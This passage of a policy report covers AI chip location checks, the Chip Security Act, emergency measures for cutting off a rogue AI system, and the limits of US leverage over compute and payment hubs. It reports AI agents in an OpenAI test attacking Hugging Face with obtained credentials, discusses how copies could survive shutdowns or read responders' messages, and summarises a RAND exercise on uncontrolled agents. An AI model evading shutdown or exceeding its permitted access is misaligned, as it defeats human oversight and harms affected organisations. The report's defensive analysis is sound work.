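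A slow reply proves very little, since the chip may be far away or the network may be congested. A missing reply is ambiguous too, because some data centres deliberately have no internet connection and a chip in a crate cannot respond. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that the method therefore cannot detect diversion between export and installation. It suggests a central register of where each chip should be, which would at least let officials see which chips had never reported.

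The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware would cost under $1 million and that the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the higher annual figure would buy only about 400 H100s. A rudimentary version has worked on H100s, and Avellar and Grunewald think a full system would take about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also rates the method as highly feasible but expects it to take two to four years. The estimates may differ partly because export officials can benefit from a check that only makes smuggling more expensive, whereas countries relying on a treaty would want one that another government could not defeat. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that determined smugglers could evade delay checks, and that anyone who took over a landmark could falsify its results.

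### Inspections and return requests

Officials have other ways to look for a missing chip. Avellar and Grunewald rate them as follows, based on their own judgement:

| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusion on the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Low |
| Remote video inspection | Medium | Medium, mainly during set-up |
| On-site inspection | High | High |
| Random return requests | High | Medium |
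| Delay-based location check | High | Low |

Fake equipment can fool inspectors. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. For an inspection, they allegedly had non-working replicas of the missing servers set up with manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check that the equipment works. A running chip can show this by sending a signed reply, which is much harder to fake than a label.

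With return requests, officials would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner a day or two to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. Suppose a tenth of a customer's chips have disappeared. The chance that 20 random requests include at least one missing chip is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

Removing a few chips would not disrupt a data centre much, because operators already replace faulty ones. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which about 0.45% needed replacing each year. The embassies would bear the main burden, as they would need secure storage and staff who could recognise fake chips.

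### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some check of this kind for exported AI chips. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*.

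The March version does not insist on location checks by signal delay. The Commerce Department could instead accept periodic inspections, statements from companies that all their chips are accounted for, or other methods it considers reliable. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so owners could prepare for them. She also shows how far the deadlines slipped between the two versions:

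| Commerce Department's task | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism for exported chips | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
| Require reports of possible diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Require the stronger mechanisms if appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

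If the March version became law in December 2026, the basic requirement could start as late as December 2027 and the stronger one as late as December 2030, though the department could move faster. The department would also have a lot of discretion over what to require. The basic requirement applies only "to the maximum extent practicable" and only to techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment. The department could keep a register of every exported chip's location and user, but it would not have to. Chips already abroad would not be covered unless their owners moved or sold them.

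In June, Huizenga proposed adding a more flexible version to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would make the reporting rule optional and let the department set different requirements for different regions and companies. The department could also waive the requirements under certain conditions, including when they would unduly burden US competitiveness. It would have to consider whether to loosen export controls on chips with these mechanisms, which might give exporters access to more markets.

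Congress passes a defence bill every year, so attaching the act to it greatly improves the act's chances. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add the act and two other chip bills to the defence bill. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed and that leaders expected to release the text within days. On 5 December the act was therefore close to passing, but it was unclear which version the final text would include.

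### What the chip industry says is possible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's main trade group, opposes the bill. Its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) calls the on-chip mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warns that rushed, costly features could undermine trust in American chips. Nvidia is a member.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia told him something different in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview with MIT Technology Review, quotes him recalling that the company's technical staff responded, "yeah, of course we can do this." He said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection alone would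 be weak evidence.

Nvidia's own products make his account more plausible. In December 2025 Nvidia announced software that lets customers monitor their chips across all their data centres. It stressed that customers would choose whether to install the software, which could read data from a chip but not change how the chip worked. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* noted that the company had not formally confirmed that the software could locate a chip. Newsroom America, however, says Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in.

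The product, Fleet Intelligence, is available for free. Nvidia says it can check every day that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. The chip signs the evidence and an Nvidia service verifies it. These signed checks work only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not on H100s and H200s, the models in the Hsu smuggling case. The software is also optional, so a smuggler would not install it. Fleet Intelligence shows that Nvidia can build much of what a location check needs, but not that the check would work against owners who want to defeat it. It is still fair to call the system as a whole "untested", but hard to call it "infeasible" given the product and the H100 prototype.

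Other objections are about customers rather than technology. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, argues that Chinese companies would advertise their chips as free of tracking. He especially worries about the bill's mention of "workload verification methods", which customers might take to mean that Washington could see what they were computing. He would rather give the Bureau of Industry and Security more money and staff. That would help with inspections, but officials would still have to choose which data centres to visit, and location reports could help them choose.

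Some companies do support the bill. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that GeoComply is one of them, but the company sells location checks and could benefit.

### Usage records, expiring licences and connection limits

A location check cannot show whether a chip in Malaysia is serving a local hospital or training a Chinese company's next model. Three other proposals would control or record a chip's use. They are less mature than location checks, and the public research contains few reliable prices for them.

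**Signed usage records** would let a regulator check a developer's claims without reading its code. A chip could count its operations and sign the total, so that the developer could not quietly change it later. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips also save occasional fingerprints of the model in training, which inspectors could compare with the developer's account of how it trained the model. Nvidia's newer chips already sign evidence about their configuration, but Nvidia's service does not report which model a chip is training. A count of operations would also not show what the work was for. The main drawback may be a loss of customers' trust, given Flynn's objection. An alternative that needs no new hardware is to audit how much compute cloud providers supply to each customer. Avellar and Grunewald rate these audits as moderately effective and relatively invasive.

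**Expiring licences** would let the seller or a government control a chip after delivery. The chip would work for a fixed time or number of operations and then need a new signed licence. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips. If the licence check is in firmware, an owner who can reinstall an older version without the check can avoid it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that H100s appear to have protection against this, but it is probably not secure enough, so new chips could be needed. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of independent licence checks into each chip, so that disabling a few would not free the rest. This design is for future chips and would not affect the millions already sold.

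A service would also have to issue the licences. If a million chips each needed a new licence every 30 days, the service would have to issue about 33,000 a day. A computer system could do that easily, but all the chips would depend on the service.

**Connection limits** would let customers use chips in small groups but not combine them into a large training cluster. A chip would exchange data at full speed only with a fixed set of partners. A 2024 RAND working paper described this idea, along with licences, as a possible condition for exporting chips that would otherwise be restricted. Customers would lose flexibility, and routine repairs would become harder. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year, the owner of 100,000 chips would need permission to add about 450 replacements to existing groups each year.

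DeepSeek's success with H800s, despite their slower connections, raises doubts about how much a limit on connecting chips would achieve. Restricting chips to a small group would be much stricter than slowing their connections, so DeepSeek's example does not show that such a limit would fail. However, developers are learning to train models across several sites, which makes fast connections between all the chips less important.

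A more general design could support all three controls. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting a secure processor beside the AI chip, in an enclosure that protects both from tampering. The processor would monitor how the chip is used and enforce rules that can change. It could also protect privacy, for instance by confirming that a chip is in a permitted area without revealing where. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that once such a device existed, adding location checks would probably take less than a year. The difficult part is building a processor and enclosure that can withstand tampering by a government with physical possession of the chip.

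### The dispute over remote disabling

Anyone who can remotely switch off chips controls a hub, even if the chips are in thousands of buildings. An intruder who took over the licensing service could refuse renewals to a country's hospitals and banks, or keep a rogue AI agent's chips running. An attacker might not need to break into the service if the cryptography behind its signatures proved weak. CrowdStrike's faulty file shows how quickly one bad instruction from a central source can spread.

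Nvidia made a similar case in August 2025, days after China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denies that its chips have any of these and argues that they never should. The chips are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems as well as AI data centres. Nvidia compares a built-in kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Security engineers normally add several layers of protection so that one flaw cannot bring down a system, but Nvidia argues that a kill switch would create a "single point of failure" that the owners of all these systems could not remove.

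Its main historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted phone calls, but the government kept copies of the keys so it could listen in with legal authority. Researchers found flaws, users distrusted it, and the project failed. The example supports Nvidia's point about trust better than its point about sabotage. The best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while avoiding the government's access, but it did not let outsiders listen to other people's calls.

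Nvidia also has a commercial interest, since any control that worries foreign buyers could reduce its sales. Part of the danger it describes already exists. Its chips accept firmware that carries Nvidia's signature, so someone who stole the signing keys could in principle prepare a harmful update that looked genuine. But customers can test updates and decide when to install them, whereas an owner could not test or delay a remote command to stop.

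One reply to Nvidia is that a chip can be located without giving anyone the power to disable it. A delay-based check needs only a signed answer from the chip and gives the landmark no way to turn the chip off. An intruder who took over the landmarks could falsify or leak location data but could not use them to disable chips. Nvidia's own software has no way to turn chips off either. Huizenga's amendment states that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, though it does not forbid one. The drawback of checking location without remote disabling is that a government that discovers a diverted chip still has to act by other means, such as prosecuting the seller or refusing further exports. Nvidia's objection is therefore strong against remote disabling but much weaker against location reports.

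Supporters of stronger controls also propose open designs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls for a fully open-source system, so that buyers and foreign governments could look for flaws and hidden functions. This would address Nvidia's complaint about controls that work without the user's knowledge. It would not remove the single point of failure, because one organisation would still hold the key to the switch. Buyers would also need a way to confirm that the factory had built the published design.

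Dividing the key among several holders deals with that problem more directly. Suppose a command to stop chips needs signatures from three of five organisations, and each has a 5% chance of being compromised in a given year. If the compromises are independent, the chance that an attacker gains at least three keys that year is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single keyholder. If all five use the same security software, the risks are not independent and the chance could be much higher.

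Expiring licences complicate this, because chips stop when the keyholders do nothing. Requiring all five signatures would make a forged licence extremely unlikely. But if each keyholder had a 5% chance of being unable to sign when renewals were due, there would be about a 23% chance that at least one was missing and every chip due for renewal would stop. If any three of the five signatures were enough, the chips would stop only if at least three keyholders were unable to sign at the same time.

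The choice of keyholders is also a political problem. If all five were American, the United States could still enforce its export controls alone, but a buyer in Malaysia or Brazil would have little reason to trust the arrangement more than a single American key. If foreign organisations held enough keys to block a shutdown, buyers would be better protected, but the United States could no longer act alone.

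## Cutting off an AI system in an emergency

Nvidia says its chips have no remote off switch. To stop an AI system in an emergency, someone therefore has to cut off something it depends on, such as its account, power supply or network connection. An operator can revoke one account in minutes with little harm to anyone else, but copies of the system may be running elsewhere. Measures that reach more copies also disrupt more of the economy, and it is less clear who has the authority to order them.

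### Five measures, from one account to the whole world

| Measure | Who can take it | What it would stop | What else it would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking an account | The organisation that uses the agent, or its bank, cloud company or model provider | What the system does through that account | Legitimate work that uses the account |
| Shutting down a data centre | Its operator, sometimes under a government or court order | Every copy in the building | Other customers' work there |
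| Joint action by cloud providers | Each provider, on its own machines | Copies in the accounts they identify | The work of customers they wrongly suspect |
| Blocking network routes | Network operators, and governments with power over them | Most traffic into and out of an area | Most other communication with that area |
| Global measures | Nobody has worldwide authority | Perhaps most long-distance communication between copies | Payments, emergency services and much else |

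On 20 August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to limit AI agents' access, monitor them and keep the ability to shut them down, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). CIR Magazine reports that the centre also wants every action to be traceable to a particular system or user. If actions can't be traced, an operator may not know which account to close.

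Whoever runs an agent's computers can usually stop it more completely than its victims can. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI could have stopped them all by ending its test, but it did not know that they were attacking anyone. Hugging Face could not have kept them out by closing one account, because they had obtained several credentials. A few days earlier, the narrower step of taking the agents' shared service offline had interrupted their communication only briefly.

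Shutting down a data centre would be more thorough but would affect many other customers. The 2025 fault in Amazon's Virginia region disrupted more than 3,500 companies even though the buildings kept running. Many cloud customers also arrange for a second building to take over if the first fails, and the same arrangement could keep an AI system running.

The five companies that hold most of the world's AI compute could cut off many more copies by acting together, but they would first have to identify the system's accounts. Suppose the companies have a million accounts in total and the AI system uses 100 of them. A detector that finds 95% of the system's accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 95 of the system's accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones. If the companies suspended every flagged account, more than 99% of the suspensions would be mistakes, and the system would still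 have five accounts.

A government can block most of a country's network connections if a few companies control them. In January 2011 Egypt ordered its main internet providers to disconnect, and most of the country was offline for about five days. The OECD estimated the direct cost at at least $90 million. An AI system on Egyptian servers could have kept running, but it would have had great difficulty reaching copies of itself abroad.

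### What governments could order in 2026

The United States, the EU and the UK all have powers that could stop some AI systems, but none of these powers is well suited to a system that spreads by itself.

In the United States, the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wire communication facilities during a war or threat of war. Congress wrote the law for telephones and telegraphs, so it is unclear whether it covers data centres. It is also unclear whether an attack by an AI system with no state behind it would count as a war or threat of war. Courts can authorise narrower action. In January 2024 the Justice Department announced that the FBI, with a court's permission, had deleted malware from hundreds of American routers hijacked by hackers linked to the Chinese state. Such an operation only works if investigators know which machines to clean. Congress was also considering an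 AI Kill Switch Act in September 2026, but TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* describes it as at a very early stage.

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission request that providers restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, and fine providers that do not comply. This could end the sale of a dangerous model in Europe, but it would do little about copies that nobody is selling. The Commission may also first evaluate the model and hold talks with the provider, which takes time.

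Britain had no AI-specific legislation when the House of Lords Library reviewed the subject. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make temporary regulations in a serious emergency, including one that disrupts communications or the supply of money. They did not use this power even during the COVID-19 pandemic, so no experience shows how well it would work against an AI system.

*Alex Sobel's amendment* (Sobel, 2026) to the UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would allow regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or AI systems in them. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had contributed to a security or operational failure that posed a catastrophic risk, and would have to report to Parliament within seven days. If officials themselves turned off the systems because an operator was not meeting its duties,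 the operator could ask the High Court to intervene or award compensation.

The amendment's definition covers AI systems that are available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. It might not cover an unreleased model that escaped during testing, like one of those behind the Hugging Face breach.

In September Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports the objection that British firms would still rely too heavily on foreign technology. This reliance also limits the effect of a British shutdown order, which could not directly turn off a server in Virginia. According to the MP Valerie Vaz, MPs had voted 255 to 77 in June to reject a clause requiring a government strategy on foreign technology.

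The government itself has asked for different powers. Martin (2026) reports in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that ministers want to be able to order data centres, energy companies and other critical firms to disable or remove a supplier's products, without publicly naming the supplier. Ministers could use these powers to remove an AI product from essential services, but the AI system could continue to run elsewhere.

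Another government amendment is meant to help officials find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* dates it to 19 October. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warns that the amendment would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Inspections could help identify a dangerous system, but stopping it would require another power. Compliance Hub (2026) expected the bill to become law in late 2026 but to have little practical effect until about 2028.

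### Why the internet is hard to shut down

If an AI system has copies all over the world, no government has legal power over all of them. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice if such a system threatened humanity. One option is to shut down the global internet to stop the copies from spreading or coordinating.

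The internet consists of about 200,000 separately run networks that tell each other which addresses they can reach. If all the largest networks stopped doing this, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of the largest networks are probably based outside the United States, and a capable AI system might find routes through smaller ones.

Another target is the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine of them are based in the United States, which makes this option more practical. But many computers keep copies of the directory's entries, so most lookups would still work for about a day after those servers were shut down. Software needs the names far less than people do, so an AI system might manage with the numerical addresses alone.

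Governments could also disconnect cables and the exchange points where networks meet. The world has more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, but a few exchanges carry a large share of the traffic. According to one estimate, 50% to 70% of all internet traffic passed through data centres in a single Virginia county in 2016. Vermeer thinks disabling the top 10 to 20 exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt a significant majority of traffic. It would not disconnect everyone, because large companies' private links, satellites and connections within countries would remain.

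Closing the busiest routes reduces the amount of data that can move more than the number of machines that can communicate. A one-terabyte model file takes about 13 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second, but about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second. A short text message takes a fraction of a second on either connection. Such a shutdown could slow the spread of new copies considerably while existing copies continued to coordinate.

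Today's internet would probably be harder to break apart than the early map of it simulated by Albert, Jeong and Barabási, which fragmented after losing its best-connected 3%, or fewer than 200 networks. If the same share applied to today's 200,000 networks, around 6,000 would have to go offline together, and their operators are spread across many countries. Those operators would also try to restore connections, whereas the simulation allowed no new links. Even if the internet did split, an AI system with copies in several fragments would survive.

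Even a successful shutdown would only contain the system. People would still have to find and remove its copies, and coordinate this work without the internet.

### Electromagnetic pulse and AI against AI

The most destructive option in Vermeer's study is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each would produce an electromagnetic pulse that could damage electronics on the ground. By his estimate, the pulse would be strong enough over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so reaching a tenth of it would require

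(0.1 × 150,000,000) / 100,000 = 150 detonations

Many of the targeted computers might survive. A metal-clad building without windows reduces the strength of the pulse inside to about a tenth, and Vermeer argues that nobody could know the real damage without carrying out the attack. It might do more harm to the electricity grid than to the computers, and people would need the grid to fight back. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the attack for a first strike and retaliate. If officials knew where the AI system was running, cutting power to those data centres would be far safer.

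Vermeer considers specialised AI programs more likely to work, but highly speculative. One type, which he calls "digital vermin", would copy itself from computer to computer and use up the capacity the rogue AI needed. Its makers might want to include an off switch for after the crisis, but the rogue AI could find and use it. Another type, "hunter/killer AI", would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It would have to defeat a capable opponent while staying under human control, but the restrictions that keep it safe could also make it less effective. Its main advantage is that people could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to gather compute from scattered machines.

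Vermeer's pessimistic conclusions apply to an extreme case. He assumes an AI system that can survive without human maintenance, whereas today's systems need people to run the power stations and data centres. He also deliberately leaves out local measures and slower, coordinated ones. His analysis is a good reason not to rely on a last-minute global solution, but it is much less relevant to an agent that has reached only a few cloud providers.

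### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Officials would have to choose among such measures quickly, perhaps without knowing what they were facing. RAND researchers explored this problem in a tabletop exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, starting in spring 2025. The researchers designed each session to last two hours and involve 10 to 16 people. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and most of the others were analysts.

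Participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. In the first turn, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, investigators had attributed the attack to uncontrolled AI agents, which were spreading worldwide and taking over factories.

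The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they would treat it as an act of war and try to pre-empt further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If an AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do both at once. Some measures made sense either way, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

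The Hugging Face breach suggests that slow attribution is a realistic problem. OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack to its own agents, even though it had the records of their actions. The fictional investigators needed only about a week to reach a similar conclusion about a much larger attack.

Participants also recognised that the government would depend heavily on private companies, some of them foreign. It would need information from the owners of affected networks to understand what the agents were doing, and the companies' cooperation to shut machines down. Participants did not know which systems were most vulnerable or how to disconnect them without causing further harm, and they said the United States had neither a plan for this nor the capabilities to carry one out.

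A tabletop exercise can reveal what experienced people overlook or disagree about, but not how likely an attack is or whether a response would work. Many participants thought an effective response to the AI agents might be nearly impossible, but the scenario assumed that the agents had already spread around the world. Participants also asked for more plans and capabilities, which is unsurprising because Smith and colleagues ran the exercise to find out which ones participants would want. The researchers made small changes between runs, so differences between the groups are hard to interpret.

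All four groups recommended measures that required large-scale coordination with companies and other countries. But only one group pointed out that the AI agents would probably have compromised much of the telecommunications network, so officials would need another trusted way to communicate.

### Responders need the same hubs

The Canadian telecoms company Rogers ran into this problem in July 2022, when a configuration error brought down its network. More than 12 million customers lost service, and debit card payments failed across the country. A review for Canada's telecoms regulator found that Rogers staff relied on the company's own phone and internet services to talk to each other. Rogers had to send them competitors' SIM cards, and it took about 14 hours to find the cause, even though nobody was attacking the network or trying to mislead the engineers.

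Responders to a rogue AI agent would also need cloud computing. In every run of the RAND exercise, at least some participants wanted to use AI for cyberdefence. Those systems would need data centres, perhaps the same ones that officials were considering shutting down, and network connections to reach infected machines. Vermeer suggests using AI tools against the rogue system before restricting the internet. Restricting it first could cut the tools off from many of the copies they were supposed to remove.

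Payment systems present a similar choice. Closing them might stop an AI agent from buying compute, but it would also stop emergency teams from paying for fuel, equipment and outside help. Banks also need working systems to freeze a suspicious account and trace where its money went, so a broad shutdown could deprive investigators of some of the evidence they need to plan a narrower one.

A hub that still works may be unsafe to use. If an AI system can read the responders' messages, it may learn which accounts they plan to close. If it can forge messages, it could send a data centre a false order to shut down or restart. Sobel's amendment would require secure channels for shutdown orders, as well as regular drills in which operators could practise receiving the orders and carrying them out safely.

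It would also require operators to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before a data centre could reopen. Restarting too early could bring the AI system back, but a hospital whose records are in that data centre might not be able to wait.

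## Why leverage over a hub weakens with use

A government that may need a hub in an emergency has a reason not to weaken its leverage over it beforehand. Leverage used for oversight weakens if its targets find substitutes or retaliate, or if companies stop trusting the government. Retaliation can work within weeks, whereas replacing a supply of advanced chips takes many years. New technology can also weaken leverage that nobody has used.

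### Substitutes for the dollar and SWIFT

China opened its own cross-border payment system, CIPS, in 2015. CIPS clears payments in yuan, so they need not pass through an American bank. It handled about 175 trillion yuan (some $24 trillion) in 2024, up from about 80 trillion yuan in 2021. The 2024 total is about a twentieth of what the American system CHIPS handles in a year. Many banks still use SWIFT to send payment instructions to CIPS.

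Russia switched currencies much faster than the rest of the world. According to its central bank, the yuan's share of payments for Russian exports rose from under 1% in 2021 to just over a third in 2023. Worldwide, the dollar was on one side of 88% of foreign exchange trades in April 2022 and 89% in April 2025, according to surveys by the Bank for International Settlements.

The dollar mattered even in payments between Russia and China. In December 2023 the United States threatened to cut off foreign banks that helped finance Russia's war industry, and many Chinese banks then delayed or refused payments from Russia. These banks could clear yuan without American help, but they did not want to lose their dollar business. Leverage of this kind seems to weaken first over the countries it has already hurt, and only if a large trading partner is willing to help them.

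### Huawei's chips

Two findings from late 2026 suggest different answers to whether Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's. One concerns Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of the site's cooling equipment to estimate how much power its computers could draw. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips the site contained.

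Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Their 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. They expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that, in a two-hour sample, users typically waited 277 milliseconds for the first piece of an answer, and the model then produced about 138 tokens, or word fragments, per second. That is fast enough for a commercial service. However, DeepSeek measured its own system and could reuse earlier calculations for most of the input. The same software also runs on Nvidia chips,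 so the sample is not evidence that DeepSeek has stopped needing them.

Both findings can be true, because developers can switch to weaker chips more easily for running a finished model than for training one. A company can divide its users among many separate groups of chips, but a large training run needs thousands of chips to work together. When DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to Huawei's chips, the South China Morning Post noted that leading Chinese models still relied on advanced American chips for training. The research firm SemiAnalysis had earlier reported that using Huawei chips delayed training of a DeepSeek model.

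This may be changing. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs as well. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer training on Western chips for at least the next few years, but to use Chinese chips at extra cost when they have to.

DeepSeek's announcement is in one respect better evidence of substitution than the Horinger site. Most chips at Horinger are Ascend 910Cs, and a teardown of that model found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled many such parts. The newer Ascend 950 depends much more on the Chinese foundry SMIC.

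Chinese factories cannot yet make enough of these chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, which is under 4% of Nvidia's expected output of 23 million H100 equivalents. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory. If it had to rely on Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11%. Epoch AI also expects each generation of Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

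On these estimates, US control over the chips needed for large-scale training would last at least eight years from the first export controls in 2022, but a US decision to allow exports could end it sooner. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million Nvidia H200s to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Because an H200 has the same processing power as an H100, these exports would provide more than three times the processing power of Huawei's output for the year.

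Other countries cannot easily switch to Huawei either. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported in September that the company had postponed selling its chips worldwide. But by December, TechNode was reporting that Huawei's cloud business was bringing an Ascend 950 computing service to customers abroad.

It is hard to say how much of this substitution the export controls caused, because China had been developing its own chips for years before 2022. But the controls did give Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and with them the money and practical experience to improve.

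### Rare earths and the American concessions of 2025

China's retaliation worked much faster. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Car makers soon ran short of magnets, and in May Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week.

By July the United States had lifted its order against selling chip design software to China and agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, which it had blocked in April. According to SemiAnalysis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said resuming Nvidia's sales was necessary to restart Chinese shipments of key materials. China therefore won a concession on AI chips about three months after restricting rare earths.

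Lutnick's statement is unusually direct evidence, but he also favoured the sales because he wanted Chinese companies to depend on American chips. China's restrictions were also a response to tariffs, so the episode does not show that export controls on AI chips alone would have provoked them.

Farrell and Newman described the concessions in their 2025 essay *The Weaponized World Economy*. In a passage that Farrell quotes in Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, they argue that the United States was "ratcheting back its own threats" to stop its adversaries from crippling vital parts of its economy. They cite a June speech in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio admitted that China had "cornered the market" for rare earths. They think the United States has to adapt now that other countries control chokepoints too, and they fault the Trump administration for weakening the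 agencies that could help the country adapt.

A second round began in late September, when the United States extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any subsidiary they owned at least half of. On 9 October, China announced that it would require licences for some foreign-made goods containing tiny amounts of its rare earths, much as American law covers chips made abroad with American technology. Three weeks later, both governments agreed to suspend these measures for a year.

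The United States gave up a rule it had issued only a month before, but kept its control over the most advanced chips and ASML's best machines. In November 2026 it also restricted remote access to chips. The threat of retaliation has made export controls riskier to use, but it has not stopped the United States from adding new ones.

China's leverage also weakens with use, but slowly. After China restricted rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, Japan took more than a decade to cut China's share of its rare-earth supply from about 90% to about 60%. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in the American mining company MP Materials and guaranteed a minimum price for its products. New mines and refineries take years to build, so the United States will remain exposed for some time.

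### What technical change does to compute-based oversight

Governments can use compute for oversight because training and running the best models takes a large number of chips. Four technical trends affect different parts of this arrangement.

**More efficient training** weakens any rule with a fixed compute threshold. In 2024, Epoch AI researchers estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would then take, two years later,

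10²⁶ × (1/2)^(24/8) = 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations

or one eighth as many. The threshold in the November 2026 rule on remote access ages in the same way. It corresponds to about 758 H100s, and at this rate those chips could do in two years what takes about 6,000 today.

Algorithmic efficiency may improve much more slowly for small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested important improvements from 2012 to 2023 and concluded that most of the measured gains came from methods whose advantage grows with model size and that small models had improved far more slowly. The largest developers can use better methods too, so efficiency does not remove the advantage of owning more chips. A government can also lower its thresholds, but it would then have to monitor more companies.

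**More computing at the time of use** weakens rules that cover only training. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, and the same model scored 88% when it used about 172 times as much compute to answer. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that such gains could undermine rules based on training compute.

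Controlling the chip supply still limits how many copies of a model someone can run and how long each can work on a problem, but this restricts large-scale use much more than a single attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on the Zero Energy network typically cost $168, so a chip shortage would hardly stop someone who wanted to carry out one attack. Running models is also the task where Huawei's chips work best as a substitute.

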